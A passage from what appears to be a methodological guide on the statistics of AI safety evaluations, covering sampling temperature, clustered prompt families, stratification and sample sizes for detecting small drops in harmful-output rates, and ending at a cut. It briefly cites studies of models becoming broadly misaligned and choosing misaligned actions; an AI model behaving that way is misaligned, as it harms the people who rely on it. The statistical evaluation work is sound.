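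In Miller's first example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the randomness of the answers adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the randomness of the answers but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total for one answer per question is therefore 1/4 at both temperatures, but averaging repeated answers to each question can bring it close to 1/12 at temperature 1 and cannot reduce it at temperature 0.

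In the second example, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions about fivefold. The evaluator gets a wrong estimate of the model's performance at temperature 1 and more irreducible noise.

The same rounding could seriously bias a harmful-output rate. If per-prompt rates follow Beta(0.02, 0.98), only 1.4% of prompts have a rate above one half, so the change in temperature alone would lower the measured rate from 2.0% to 1.4%. That drop is larger than the half-point safety gain in the running example. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real responses contain many tokens and the most likely token at each step does not always lead to the most likely kind of response.

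Experiments have found that raising the temperature can lower or raise the rate of unsafe responses. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1.0, at a rate of 3.0% compared with an average of 5.9% over all four temperatures. Larsen attributes this to less coherent responses at high temperature. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that unsafe rates for a version of OLMo 3 7B stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one set of prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, but rose to 8.3% at 1.3.

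At temperature zero, VibeThinker-3B, the baseline model in that work, often fell into repetition, and on 435 of 1,200 prompts it never finished its reasoning and so gave no final answer. Its unsafe rate on 200 prompts was 7% in one run at temperature zero and 10% in another, but 15.4% at temperature 0.6. The unfinished responses probably explain part of this gap. An evaluator who used temperature zero to get a more precise figure would have underestimated how often the model gives unsafe responses at ordinary settings.

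The test is not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. Two runs of the OLMo model at that setting gave unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0% on the same prompts, and only 63% of the responses were identical. Messing adds that always choosing the most likely token can hide a model's uncertainty without removing it, because the model produces one answer even when several are almost equally likely.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, fit Miller's argument. Temperature changed the balance between the two sources of noise, but total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8. Lowering the temperature therefore improves precision little when the evaluator samples one response per prompt, and may reduce it when the evaluator samples several.

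For tests with single-token answers, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token directly from the model. This removes the randomness of the answers without changing the average, and in the first example it cuts the variance by two-thirds. The method rarely helps in a safety evaluation, because a judge usually needs a whole response to decide whether it is harmful. The evaluator then has to sample responses at the temperature of interest and average the results.

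### Counting prompts or counting responses in the Claude 2 model card

When an evaluator samples several responses per prompt, "the harmful-output rate" can refer to two different figures. Kaur illustrates this with the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses at temperature 1 to each of 328 prompts that it had held back from training. According to the card, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases.

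Four of the 328 prompts were flagged, or 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. This estimates the share of prompts that produce a flagged case when the model has five tries. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about deployment should be based on the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is not in the card. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. According to the card, the harm appeared in about half of the sampled responses for one flagged prompt.

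Sampling more responses per prompt leaves the expected share of harmful responses unchanged, but it increases the share of prompts with at least one. If the rate of harmful responses varies across prompts as Beta(0.02, 0.98), which has a mean of 2%, about 4.5% of prompts would produce at least one harmful response in five tries and 6% in ten. Two laboratories could therefore report different shares of failed prompts for the same model just because one sampled more responses.

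Kaur recommends that laboratories state whether they are counting prompts or responses and give the exact number of harmful cases in the same unit. They should also report the number of responses per prompt, along with the intra-prompt correlation or the effective sample size. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents for leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none reported with a description of how strongly the responses were correlated.

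## Related prompts and different contexts

The formulas so far treat each prompt as an independent draw, but evaluators rarely build tests that way. They may write one dangerous request and reword it many times, or paste dozens of requests into the same jailbreak template. They also decide how many prompts to include from each language, harm category or other context.

A cluster is a group of related prompts, such as paraphrases of one request, that happens to be in the test. Another test of the same kind would contain different groups, so clusters raise the variance of the average harmful-output rate. A stratum is a context that the evaluator deliberately includes in a known proportion. Every version of the test would contain the same proportion of it, so strata can lower the variance.

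### Families of paraphrases and templates

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts in 40 families of 25, and each family rewords a single request. A model that responds harmfully to one wording is more likely to respond harmfully to another. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same family, and *m* now stands for the number of prompts per family, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

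The formula for the design effect of repeated responses to one prompt also works for related prompts. Kaur applies it to safety benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

If the average rate of harmful responses is 2%, even a correlation of 0.1 within a family of prompts means that when one prompt draws a harmful response, another in the family has about a 12% chance of doing so. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which raises it from 0.44 to 0.82 percentage points.

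Adding more reworded prompts to each family helps little. With 50 prompts in each of the 40 families, the effective number rises only from 294 to 339, and it can't exceed 400 without more families. Doubling the number of families instead raises it to 588.

If families differ in size, using the average size gives a reasonable approximation of the design effect, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). The approximation fails when one family dominates. If one family has 610 prompts and the other 39 have 10 each, the average is still 25, but the true design effect is 38.5 and the effective number of prompts is about 26.

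Evaluators can avoid assuming a correlation by computing a clustered standard error from the results. For each family *f*, they subtract the overall average from every prompt's score and add up the differences to get *D*<sub>f</sub>. With *n* prompts in total, the clustered standard error is

√( Σ *D*<sub>f</sub>² ) / *n*

If 20 harmful responses come from 20 different families, the formula gives 0.32 percentage points. If they come from four families, with five in each, it gives 0.95. The ordinary formula gives 0.44 in both cases because it doesn't account for which family a prompt belongs to.

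Miller measured the effect of clustering on three tests, using Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM repeats each math problem in ten languages. The last column of the table below gives the correlation that the design-effect formula implies for groups of average size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error divided by ordinary one | Implied correlation |
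|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

All three tests measure correct answers, and paraphrases of a harmful request could be more alike or less alike than questions about the same passage. The range is still a reason not to use one standard correction for every test.

Some alignment researchers already group related prompts into families. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data. It treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. One set of prompts has 195 identifiers but only 75 distinct prompts. If paraphrases behaved identically, counting all 195 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.6.

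### Tests with only a few families

The clustered standard error is unreliable when a test has few families. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) showed this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants from each of 10 templates.

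The ordinary 95% interval for the ten-template test contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu also tried a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, and its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time.

The bootstrap did worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories, the bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 53% of the time. With only one repository, the intervals never did, because variation between repositories can't be estimated from a single one.

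Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from other data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In the tests concentrated on few sources, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The other data can be a pilot, for which Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources, or earlier models' results on the same test. A safety team that reuses its prompts therefore already has much of the data it needs. But the correlation can change from one model to the next, so a value from before safety training may not hold afterwards. On SWE-bench, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across submissions.

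The remedy also worked less well when Qiu scored the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 76% for the ten-template test. A safety evaluation that counts a prompt as failed if any of several responses is harmful uses the same kind of score, so it may need more than this remedy.

### Contexts in fixed proportions

The same groups can act as clusters or as strata, depending on how the evaluator draws the test. Qiu divided the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When Qiu drew 12 groups at random and used all their problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.87 times as large as when every draw had the same mix of groups. With the mix fixed, even the ordinary interval was wide enough.

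Suppose 80% of a model's use is in an ordinary context, where 0.5% of outputs are harmful, and 20% is in a risky context, where 8% are harmful. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.0%. If the evaluator draws prompts at random from all use, the number from the risky context varies by chance, which adds to the variance of the estimated rate.

A stratified test fixes the number from each context. If context *h* makes up a share *W*<sub>h</sub> of use and has a harmful-output rate *p*<sub>h</sub>, and the evaluator draws *n*<sub>h</sub> prompts from it, then the estimate is the sum of the measured rates multiplied by their shares. Its variance is

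Σ *W*<sub>h</sub>² *p*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>) / *n*<sub>h</sub>

The table applies this to 1,000 prompts with one response each.

| Design | Ordinary prompts | Risky prompts | Standard error, percentage points | Variance compared with random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from all use | about 800 | about 200 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Proportional | 800 | 200 | 0.43 | 95% |
| Half from each context | 500 | 500 | 0.35 | 63% |
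| Mostly risky | 200 | 800 | 0.44 | 100% |

Proportional sampling cuts the variance by only about 5%, because most of the variance comes from differences within each context. Drawing half the prompts from the risky context cuts it by about 37%, which makes 1,000 prompts as informative as 1,600 random ones. The evaluator must then reweight the results, because the test contains far more risky prompts than real use does. Without reweighting, the share of harmful responses would be about 4.25%.

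Adding a prompt in context *h* lowers the variance by about *W*<sub>h</sub>²*S*<sub>h</sub>²/*n*<sub>h</sub>², where *S*<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of scores within that context, √(*p*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>)). If this reduction is larger in one context than in another, moving prompts to that context lowers the overall variance. The best split makes the reduction equal in every context, so the number of prompts in each is proportional to *W*<sub>h</sub>*S*<sub>h</sub>. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, it assigns 49% of prompts to the risky context, so an even split is almost ideal.

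Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation for each context in advance, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, whereas proportional allocation requires only each context's share of use. Estimates from a small pilot can be badly wrong when harm is rare. If 0.5% of responses to ordinary prompts are harmful, a pilot of 100 such prompts will find no harmful response about 61% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further prompts to a context that accounts for 80% of use.

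Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* by adding a constant to each estimated standard deviation. They have a smaller model answer every question ten times, group the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varies, and sample more heavily from the groups with more variation. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, this cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. Their constant is large enough that one group's sampling rate can be at most five-thirds of another's. Given the true harm rates in the safety example, their formula would assign only 24% of prompts to the risky context and cut the variance by about 15%.

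Another approach updates the allocation as results arrive. The algorithm in *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps a probability distribution for the variance in each stratum and draws a value from each distribution. It then takes the next observation from the stratum where, given those values, it would most reduce the variance of the overall estimate. The algorithm can still sample a stratum with no failures so far, because that stratum's variance remains uncertain.

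No allocation of prompts across contexts can correct for wrong usage shares. If the risky context makes up 10% of use rather than 20%, the true overall rate is 1.25%, but an evaluator who weights it at 20% will still report about 2.0%. That error is larger than any standard error in the table. Developers who don't know how their model is used should report the rate for each context separately, or show how the overall rate changes under several plausible sets of shares.

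### MMLU-Pro regrouped by subject

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that the choice of groups can change how many model comparisons a test can resolve. Kotawala compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. A comparison counts as unresolved if the test has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. When Kotawala treated the questions as independent, four of the nine comparisons were unresolved. Treating each subject as a cluster raised this to six.

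The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 percentage points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect a gap of this size. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and the correlation between questions in a subject was 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, the design effect is 31.5, which raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

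Kotawala then tried other groupings. Splitting each subject in two left five comparisons unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random grouping left four unresolved, as expected, because the questions in a random group have nothing in common.

Some of these results matter more than others for whether the rankings are sound. The subject correction is right if the claim is about subjects in general, because the 14 subjects are then a sample. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects in their present proportions, they are strata, and the correction is too severe. Treating the difficulty groups as clusters is even harder to defend, because Kotawala formed them by dividing the questions into quarters, and a new test could be divided the same way.

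Kotawala calculated the correlations from the differences between two models' scores, and evaluators of safety training should do the same. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, explains why. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt gave a design effect of 5.90 for overall proportions. That factor would be wrong for a comparison between models, because all four answered the same prompts and shared differences between prompts cancel out.

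To compare a model before and after training, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula above to the prompts' changes in score. A family that draws five harmful responses both before and after training then adds almost nothing to the standard error, while one that goes from five to none adds a great deal. Clustering therefore still matters if safety training fixes some whole families and leaves others unchanged.

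### Error bars from eight prompt variations

A published error bar is hard to interpret without knowing what varied. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with and without extra documents about AI systems behaving well. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The extra documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios they covered.

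Their error bars show the standard error over eight variations of the prompt (four formats, each with two answer orders). For the model without the extra documents, the standard error is about two percentage points, so its rates under the eight variations had a standard deviation of roughly six points. The bars therefore measure sensitivity to the layout of the question, and would stay about the same if the test had ten times as many questions.

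The two answer orders are also better understood as strata. Every question appears in both orders, so a preference for the first answer largely cancels out of the average, but it still increases the spread among the eight results and widens the bars. Tice and colleagues found this preference was strongest in the model without the extra documents, which also has one of the widest bars.

The error bars do not include uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the 2,671 questions were independent, this would add a standard error of at most one percentage point to the 45% figure. It could add more, because a language model wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents, and questions from the same document form a family of related questions. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs, since Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training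 with different random seeds.

The fall from 45% to 9% is far too large for the choice of questions or layouts to explain. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, so the variation that the published error bars leave out matters more there. The difference is nearly three standard errors if one uses those bars and treats the models' results as independent, but the bars don't show whether a new set of questions or a repeated training run would give the same result.

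### Whether prompts are a random sample

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Experimenters usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population but treat the words or pictures in the experiment as fixed. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* recounts that Coleman raised the problem in 1964 and Herbert Clark made it well known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An experiment with 20 nouns and 20 verbs may find a difference that would disappear with other words. Testing more people on the same words would only make the spurious difference look more certain.

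In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives, in extreme cases, at ten or more times the intended rate. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, observed that researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, for instance when they used photographs of particular people to measure attitudes to racial groups. *The generalizability crisis* extends this criticism to tasks and research sites.

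Safety prompts often combine two ingredients that both vary in this way. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example pair each of 40 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreaks. If differences between requests account for 10% of the variance in single outcomes, clustering by request gives an effective number of 294. If differences between jailbreaks account for another 10%, the variance of the average is proportional to

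0.1/40 + 0.1/25 + 0.8/1,000

and the effective number falls to 137. An evaluator who clusters only by request will miss this, because the same jailbreaks recur in every family.

Measurements support the earlier objection that nobody draws safety prompts at random. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. But the result makes it hard to treat the benchmarks as a random sample of what users ask.

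Kotawala makes the assumption anyway because, without it, the gap between two models on a given set of prompts is a fixed quantity and needs no test. That is right, apart from the randomness of the responses, and an evaluator who rejects the assumption has no margin of error for prompts outside the test. But developers who say that training made a model safer almost always mean on those prompts too. Leaving prompt variation out of the margin of error means assuming that a different set of prompts would have given the same result, which is much less plausible than treating the prompts as roughly a random sample.

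This reply justifies including the variation between prompts. The interval still does not account for error from unrepresentative prompts, and adding prompts from the same source will not reduce that error.

Treating every factor as random can also be a mistake. Forster and Dickinson found that tests that allow for variation in both participants and words were very conservative when the words hardly differed, so they would miss real effects. And if a product supports 12 languages and the test covers all 12 in the right proportions, the evaluator doesn't need to allow for other languages, although the prompts within each language are still a sample.

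## How many prompts it takes to detect a modest safety gain

Detecting a drop in the rate of harmful outputs from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 prompts per model if the evaluators treat the two sets of responses as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt can reduce this to about 6,200, and sampling ten responses to each prompt can reduce it to about 790. All three figures come from the same formula with different variances.

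### The sample-size formula

Suppose that training lowers the rate by δ and that the evaluators measure this gain with a standard error SE. Over many repetitions of the evaluation, the measured gains would follow a roughly normal distribution centred on δ. A two-sided test at the 5% threshold declares a gain when the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, 80% of the measured gains must lie above that line. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, the design must satisfy

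δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE

The true gain must therefore be 2.80 times the standard error. To detect a gain of half a percentage point, the evaluators need a standard error of about 0.18 points, less than a third of the 0.59 points they get from 1,000 prompts per model.

The standard error is √(*V*/*n*), where *n* is the number of prompts and *V* is the variance of the difference that a single prompt contributes. Solving for *n* gives

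*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² *V* / δ²

Here *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 and comes from the significance threshold, while *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 and comes from the power. The square of their sum is 7.85. For two independent sets of responses, *V* is the sum of the two models' variances, *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). In the running example this is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344, and

*n* = 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

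Sabr Research's guide *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses a slightly different formula, which averages the two rates when setting the significance threshold. Here, the two formulas give sample sizes that differ by only a few prompts. Sabr Research also checked its formula by simulation. The formula requires 4,724 questions to detect a rise in accuracy from 85% to 87%, and a simulated test of that size had 80.2% power.

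If the number of prompts is fixed, the evaluators can turn the formula round to find the minimum detectable gain:

δ = 2.80 √(*V*/*n*)

*V* depends on the rate after training, and so on the gain itself. Assuming a trained rate of 1.5%, the formula gives a gain of 1.64 points with 1,000 prompts. That gain would put the trained rate at 0.36%, which has a lower variance and so gives a smaller gain. After a few repetitions, the calculation converges on 1.41 points.

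| Prompts per model | Minimum detectable gain from 2.0%, percentage points | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.59% |
| 2,000 | 1.06 | 0.94% |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 1.48% |
| 50,000 | 0.24 | 1.76% |

### Smaller gains and rarer harms

Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of prompts. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.75% takes about 46,200 prompts per model, 4.3 times as many as detecting a fall to 1.5%. The factor is slightly above four because the trained model's variance is higher at a rate of 1.75% than at 1.5%. Raising the power from 80% to 90% has a smaller effect, increasing the number of prompts needed to detect the half-point gain from 10,800 to about 14,400.

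The number of prompts needed also depends on the starting rate of harmful responses. If training removes a quarter of them, detecting the change takes about 11,000 prompts per model when the rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, and about 110,000 when it falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. In both cases the untrained model gives roughly 220 harmful responses and the trained model roughly 165. Evaluators need about that many to detect a cut of one quarter, so they need more prompts when harmful responses are rarer.

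A harder test produces more failures from the same number of prompts. If the untrained model fails on 20% of the prompts, about 900 prompts per model are enough to detect a fall to 15%. But training that removes a quarter of the failures on hard prompts may remove a different share on ordinary ones.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

If both models answer the same prompts, evaluators can learn more by comparing responses prompt by prompt than by comparing each model's total number of harmful responses. Only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one model gives a harmful response, provide evidence about which model is safer.

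McNemar's test uses only these prompts. Let *B* be the number on which only the untrained model fails and *C* the number on which only the trained model fails. If training made no difference to the overall rate, a discordant prompt would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(*B* − *C*) / √(*B* + *C*)

and the result is significant at the 5% level when this is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With few discordant prompts, evaluators can calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

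The table uses the earlier test of 1,000 prompts, on which the untrained model failed 20 times and the trained model 15. An unpaired test gives a P value of 0.39 regardless of which prompts the models failed on. The P value from McNemar's test depends on how many prompts both models failed on.

| Prompts both models failed | Only the untrained model failed | Only the trained model failed | P value, McNemar's test | P value, exact version |
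|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 12 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the gain is significant under the approximate test but not under the exact one. The exact test cannot reach the 5% threshold with fewer than six discordant prompts, even if all of them favour the trained model. Kotawala simulated several versions of the test on 500 questions and found that their false-positive rates were all within about one percentage point of 5%. The exact version had about three percentage points less power than the ordinary one.

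To plan a paired test, the evaluators can use the same sample-size formula with a different variance. If *b* and *c* are the expected shares of prompts in the two discordant groups, the gain is *b* − *c* and

*V* = *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²

Suppose the intra-prompt correlation is 0.5 and training lowers every per-prompt failure rate by a quarter. With one response per prompt from each model, both models fail on 0.77% of prompts, only the untrained model fails on 1.24%, and only the trained model fails on 0.74%. The variance *V* is then 0.0197 instead of 0.0344, and the number of prompts needed falls from 10,800 to about 6,200. Of these, the evaluators would expect only the untrained model to fail on about 76 and only the trained model to fail on about 45. The two models would have the same outcome on the other 6,000 or so prompts, which do not affect the test statistic.

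Sabr Research shows that a paired test needs fewer questions when the models agree more often. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% takes 6,039 questions in an unpaired test. A paired test needs 4,904 if the models agree on 75% of the questions, and 1,372 if they agree on 93%. These agreement rates are a poor guide to the reduction when harm is rare, because two models that are nearly always safe will agree on most prompts even if their failures are unrelated. In the running example, the two models agree on 98% of prompts, but they would agree on 96.6% if their failures were unrelated.

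Discordant prompts also appear when the model has not changed. *SafeStart* (2026) examines whether models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks become less safe when they use fewer sub-networks to save computing power. It counts how many of 472 requests change from a safe response to a harmful one and how many change the other way. As a check, each original model was rerun four times with the requests in a different order. Across 84 such comparisons, the overall harmful-output rate moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points, or 13 requests. A test with 472 requests could not reliably detect a half-point gain.

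### Repeated responses in a paired comparison

A second way to write *V* separates the choice of prompts from the randomness of responses. Miller gives the sample-size formula in this form, for *K*<sub>A</sub> responses per prompt from one model and *K*<sub>B</sub> from the other:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

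The term ω² is the variance across prompts in how much training changes the per-prompt rate. The terms σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the average variances of a single response to a given prompt, before and after training. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the contribution of these two terms but not that of ω².

With a correlation of 0.5 and a proportional gain, ω² is 0.0006, while the response terms are 0.0098 and 0.0093. With one response per prompt, about 97% of the variance comes from randomness in the responses. Sampling ten responses per prompt from each model cuts the number of prompts needed from about 6,200 to about 790. It also raises the number of responses per model from about 6,200 to 7,900, so it saves money only if prompts are expensive compared with responses.

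| Intra-prompt correlation | Prompts, one response each | Prompts, ten responses each | Responses per model with ten each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,800 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 1,020 | 10,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,200 | 790 | 7,900 |
| 0.9 | 2,500 | 560 | 5,600 |

At a correlation of 0.5, evaluators who sampled ten responses per prompt would need about 5,400 prompts if they ignored the pairing, rather than 790. Pairing reduces the number because prompts that are dangerous for both models raise both rates together, and this shared effect mostly cancels out in a paired comparison.

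The proportional gain is a favourable assumption, because ω² is larger if training fixes some prompts and leaves others unchanged. Even with a proportional gain, evaluators cannot keep replacing prompts with more responses per prompt. With unlimited responses per prompt, the formula requires only about 190 prompts, but under the Beta(0.02, 0.98) distribution only about three would have a per-prompt rate above one half. The result would depend heavily on those three, and the normal approximation behind the formula would fail.

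An evaluation needs still more prompts when they come in related families. Miller gives versions of the three variance terms that account for this clustering and can be used in the same formula. If each family has 25 prompts and the changes in score within a family have a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 1.48, and the paired test with one response per prompt needs about 9,100 prompts instead of 6,200.

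In Miller's example, which assumes continuous scores and no randomness in the answers, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That is a sensible minimum for detecting differences of a few points between capable models, but far too few for detecting a half-point safety gain with one response per prompt.

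### The power of public safety benchmarks

Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate after training. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. None of the eight reaches 80%, although four do when the starting rate is 8%.

These percentages match a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. With the two-sided test used in the running example, the power would be about 15% for AdvBench and 13% for HarmBench. Kaur reports that 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided test. The two-sided figure is about nine times the size of AdvBench.

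These calculations all assume that the two models' results are unpaired and the prompts are independent. Pairing the results would reduce the number of prompts needed for a two-sided test to about 3,100, if the intra-prompt correlation were 0.5 and training halved every per-prompt rate. If the prompts were clustered, as in Kaur's example of paraphrase families, the design effect of 3.4 would raise the unpaired requirement from 4,670 to nearly 16,000.

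Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them on each test. An evaluation would need fewer prompts if the model fails AdvBench much more often than 1% of the time, and more if it almost never fails. The results still show that a non-significant difference on either benchmark is weak evidence about whether training halved a rate near 1%.

### How much pairing saves on real tests

Kotawala measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed by comparing five open-weight language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four public benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Comparing every pair of models on each benchmark gave 40 comparisons. In the median comparison, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. For the middle half of the comparisons, this ratio ranged from 1.60 to 2.75.

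The saving is close to 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. It was sometimes much larger on MMLU-Pro, where several of the top models are versions of one another and have correlations above 0.9. A model before and after safety training may not reach correlations that high when evaluators sample one random response per prompt, because even two responses from the same model then have a correlation of only ρ, the intra-prompt correlation. If ρ is 0.5, pairing can save a factor of about two at most for models with similar rates. The factor is 1.75 in the running example. Evaluators have to average several responses to each prompt to get a larger saving.

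Kotawala also checked the paired formula on real data from three pairs of models, repeatedly drawing the recommended number of questions from the full results and running McNemar's test on each sample. The test's power was between 79.6% and 82.7%, close to the intended 80%.

#### A factor-of-two error

Kotawala warns that multiplying an unpaired calculator's answer by (1 − *r*) to allow for pairing can give half the correct number of questions. Some formulas are designed for measuring one model against a fixed value, so they leave out the second model's variance, which a comparison of two models has to include.

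In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The correct number of questions is 1,028, but the shortcut gives 515. In the running safety example, the same mistake would give about 3,050 prompts instead of 6,200, and a test of that size would have only 50% power.

The documentation for *pwr*, a package for the statistical language R, contradicts Kotawala's claim that the package's two-proportion function leads to this error. The *pwr vignette* shows the function returning about 392 people per group for a standardised difference of 0.2. That figure already includes the variance of both groups, so multiplying it by (1 − *r*) would give roughly the right answer. The mistake can still occur with the package's one-sample function, which returns half as many. A safe check is to enter a case with a known answer, such as the 10,800 prompts for a fall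 from 2.0% to 1.5%.

Kotawala also wrongly describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired. Miller subtracts the covariance between the two models when defining ω² and states that the formula assumes a paired analysis. With one response per prompt and harmful-or-not scores, the two formulas are the same. The 2.15-fold saving is a real advantage of paired tests over unpaired ones, but not an improvement on Miller's formula.

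### Power analysis by simulation

The formulas assume that the measured gain is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold with few failures, families of very different sizes or an unusual test. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by simulating the whole evaluation on a computer:

1. Run a pilot with several responses per prompt, and fit a distribution of per-prompt rates to the results, for example with the Beta-binomial model.
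2. Draw a per-prompt rate for each of the *n* prompts in the planned test. If the prompts come in families, draw the families first.
3. Apply the gain to these rates to get the trained model's rates. For the running example, multiply each one by 0.75.
4. Draw *K* responses to each prompt from each model, and label them harmful or not, with labelling errors if the judge's error rates are known.
5. Run exactly the test planned for the real results, and record whether it finds a significant gain.
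6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. The share of repetitions with a significant gain is the power.

If the power is below 80%, the evaluators increase *n* and try again. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of a power estimate near 80% is 0.4 percentage points.

The evaluators should also run the simulation with no gain, giving both models the same per-prompt rates. A test at the 5% threshold should then find a significant difference in either direction about 5% of the time. If the rate is much higher, the planned analysis is faulty and its estimated power can't be trusted. For example, an analysis that treats ten responses to the same prompt as independent may detect the half-point gain more often, but only because it produces significant results too often even when there is no gain.

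A simulation lets evaluators test different assumptions about the gain, such as that it occurs on only some prompts. They can also compare designs that use the same total number of responses, for instance 6,000 prompts with one response each and 1,200 prompts with five each.

*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates evaluations and estimates the smallest effects they can detect. An earlier study of language-processing research, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, also provided notebooks for power analysis. It concluded that underpowered experiments were common in the field. On several tasks in GLUE, a popular benchmark with some small test sets, these included most attempts to beat the best existing model.

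### Errors in the pilot

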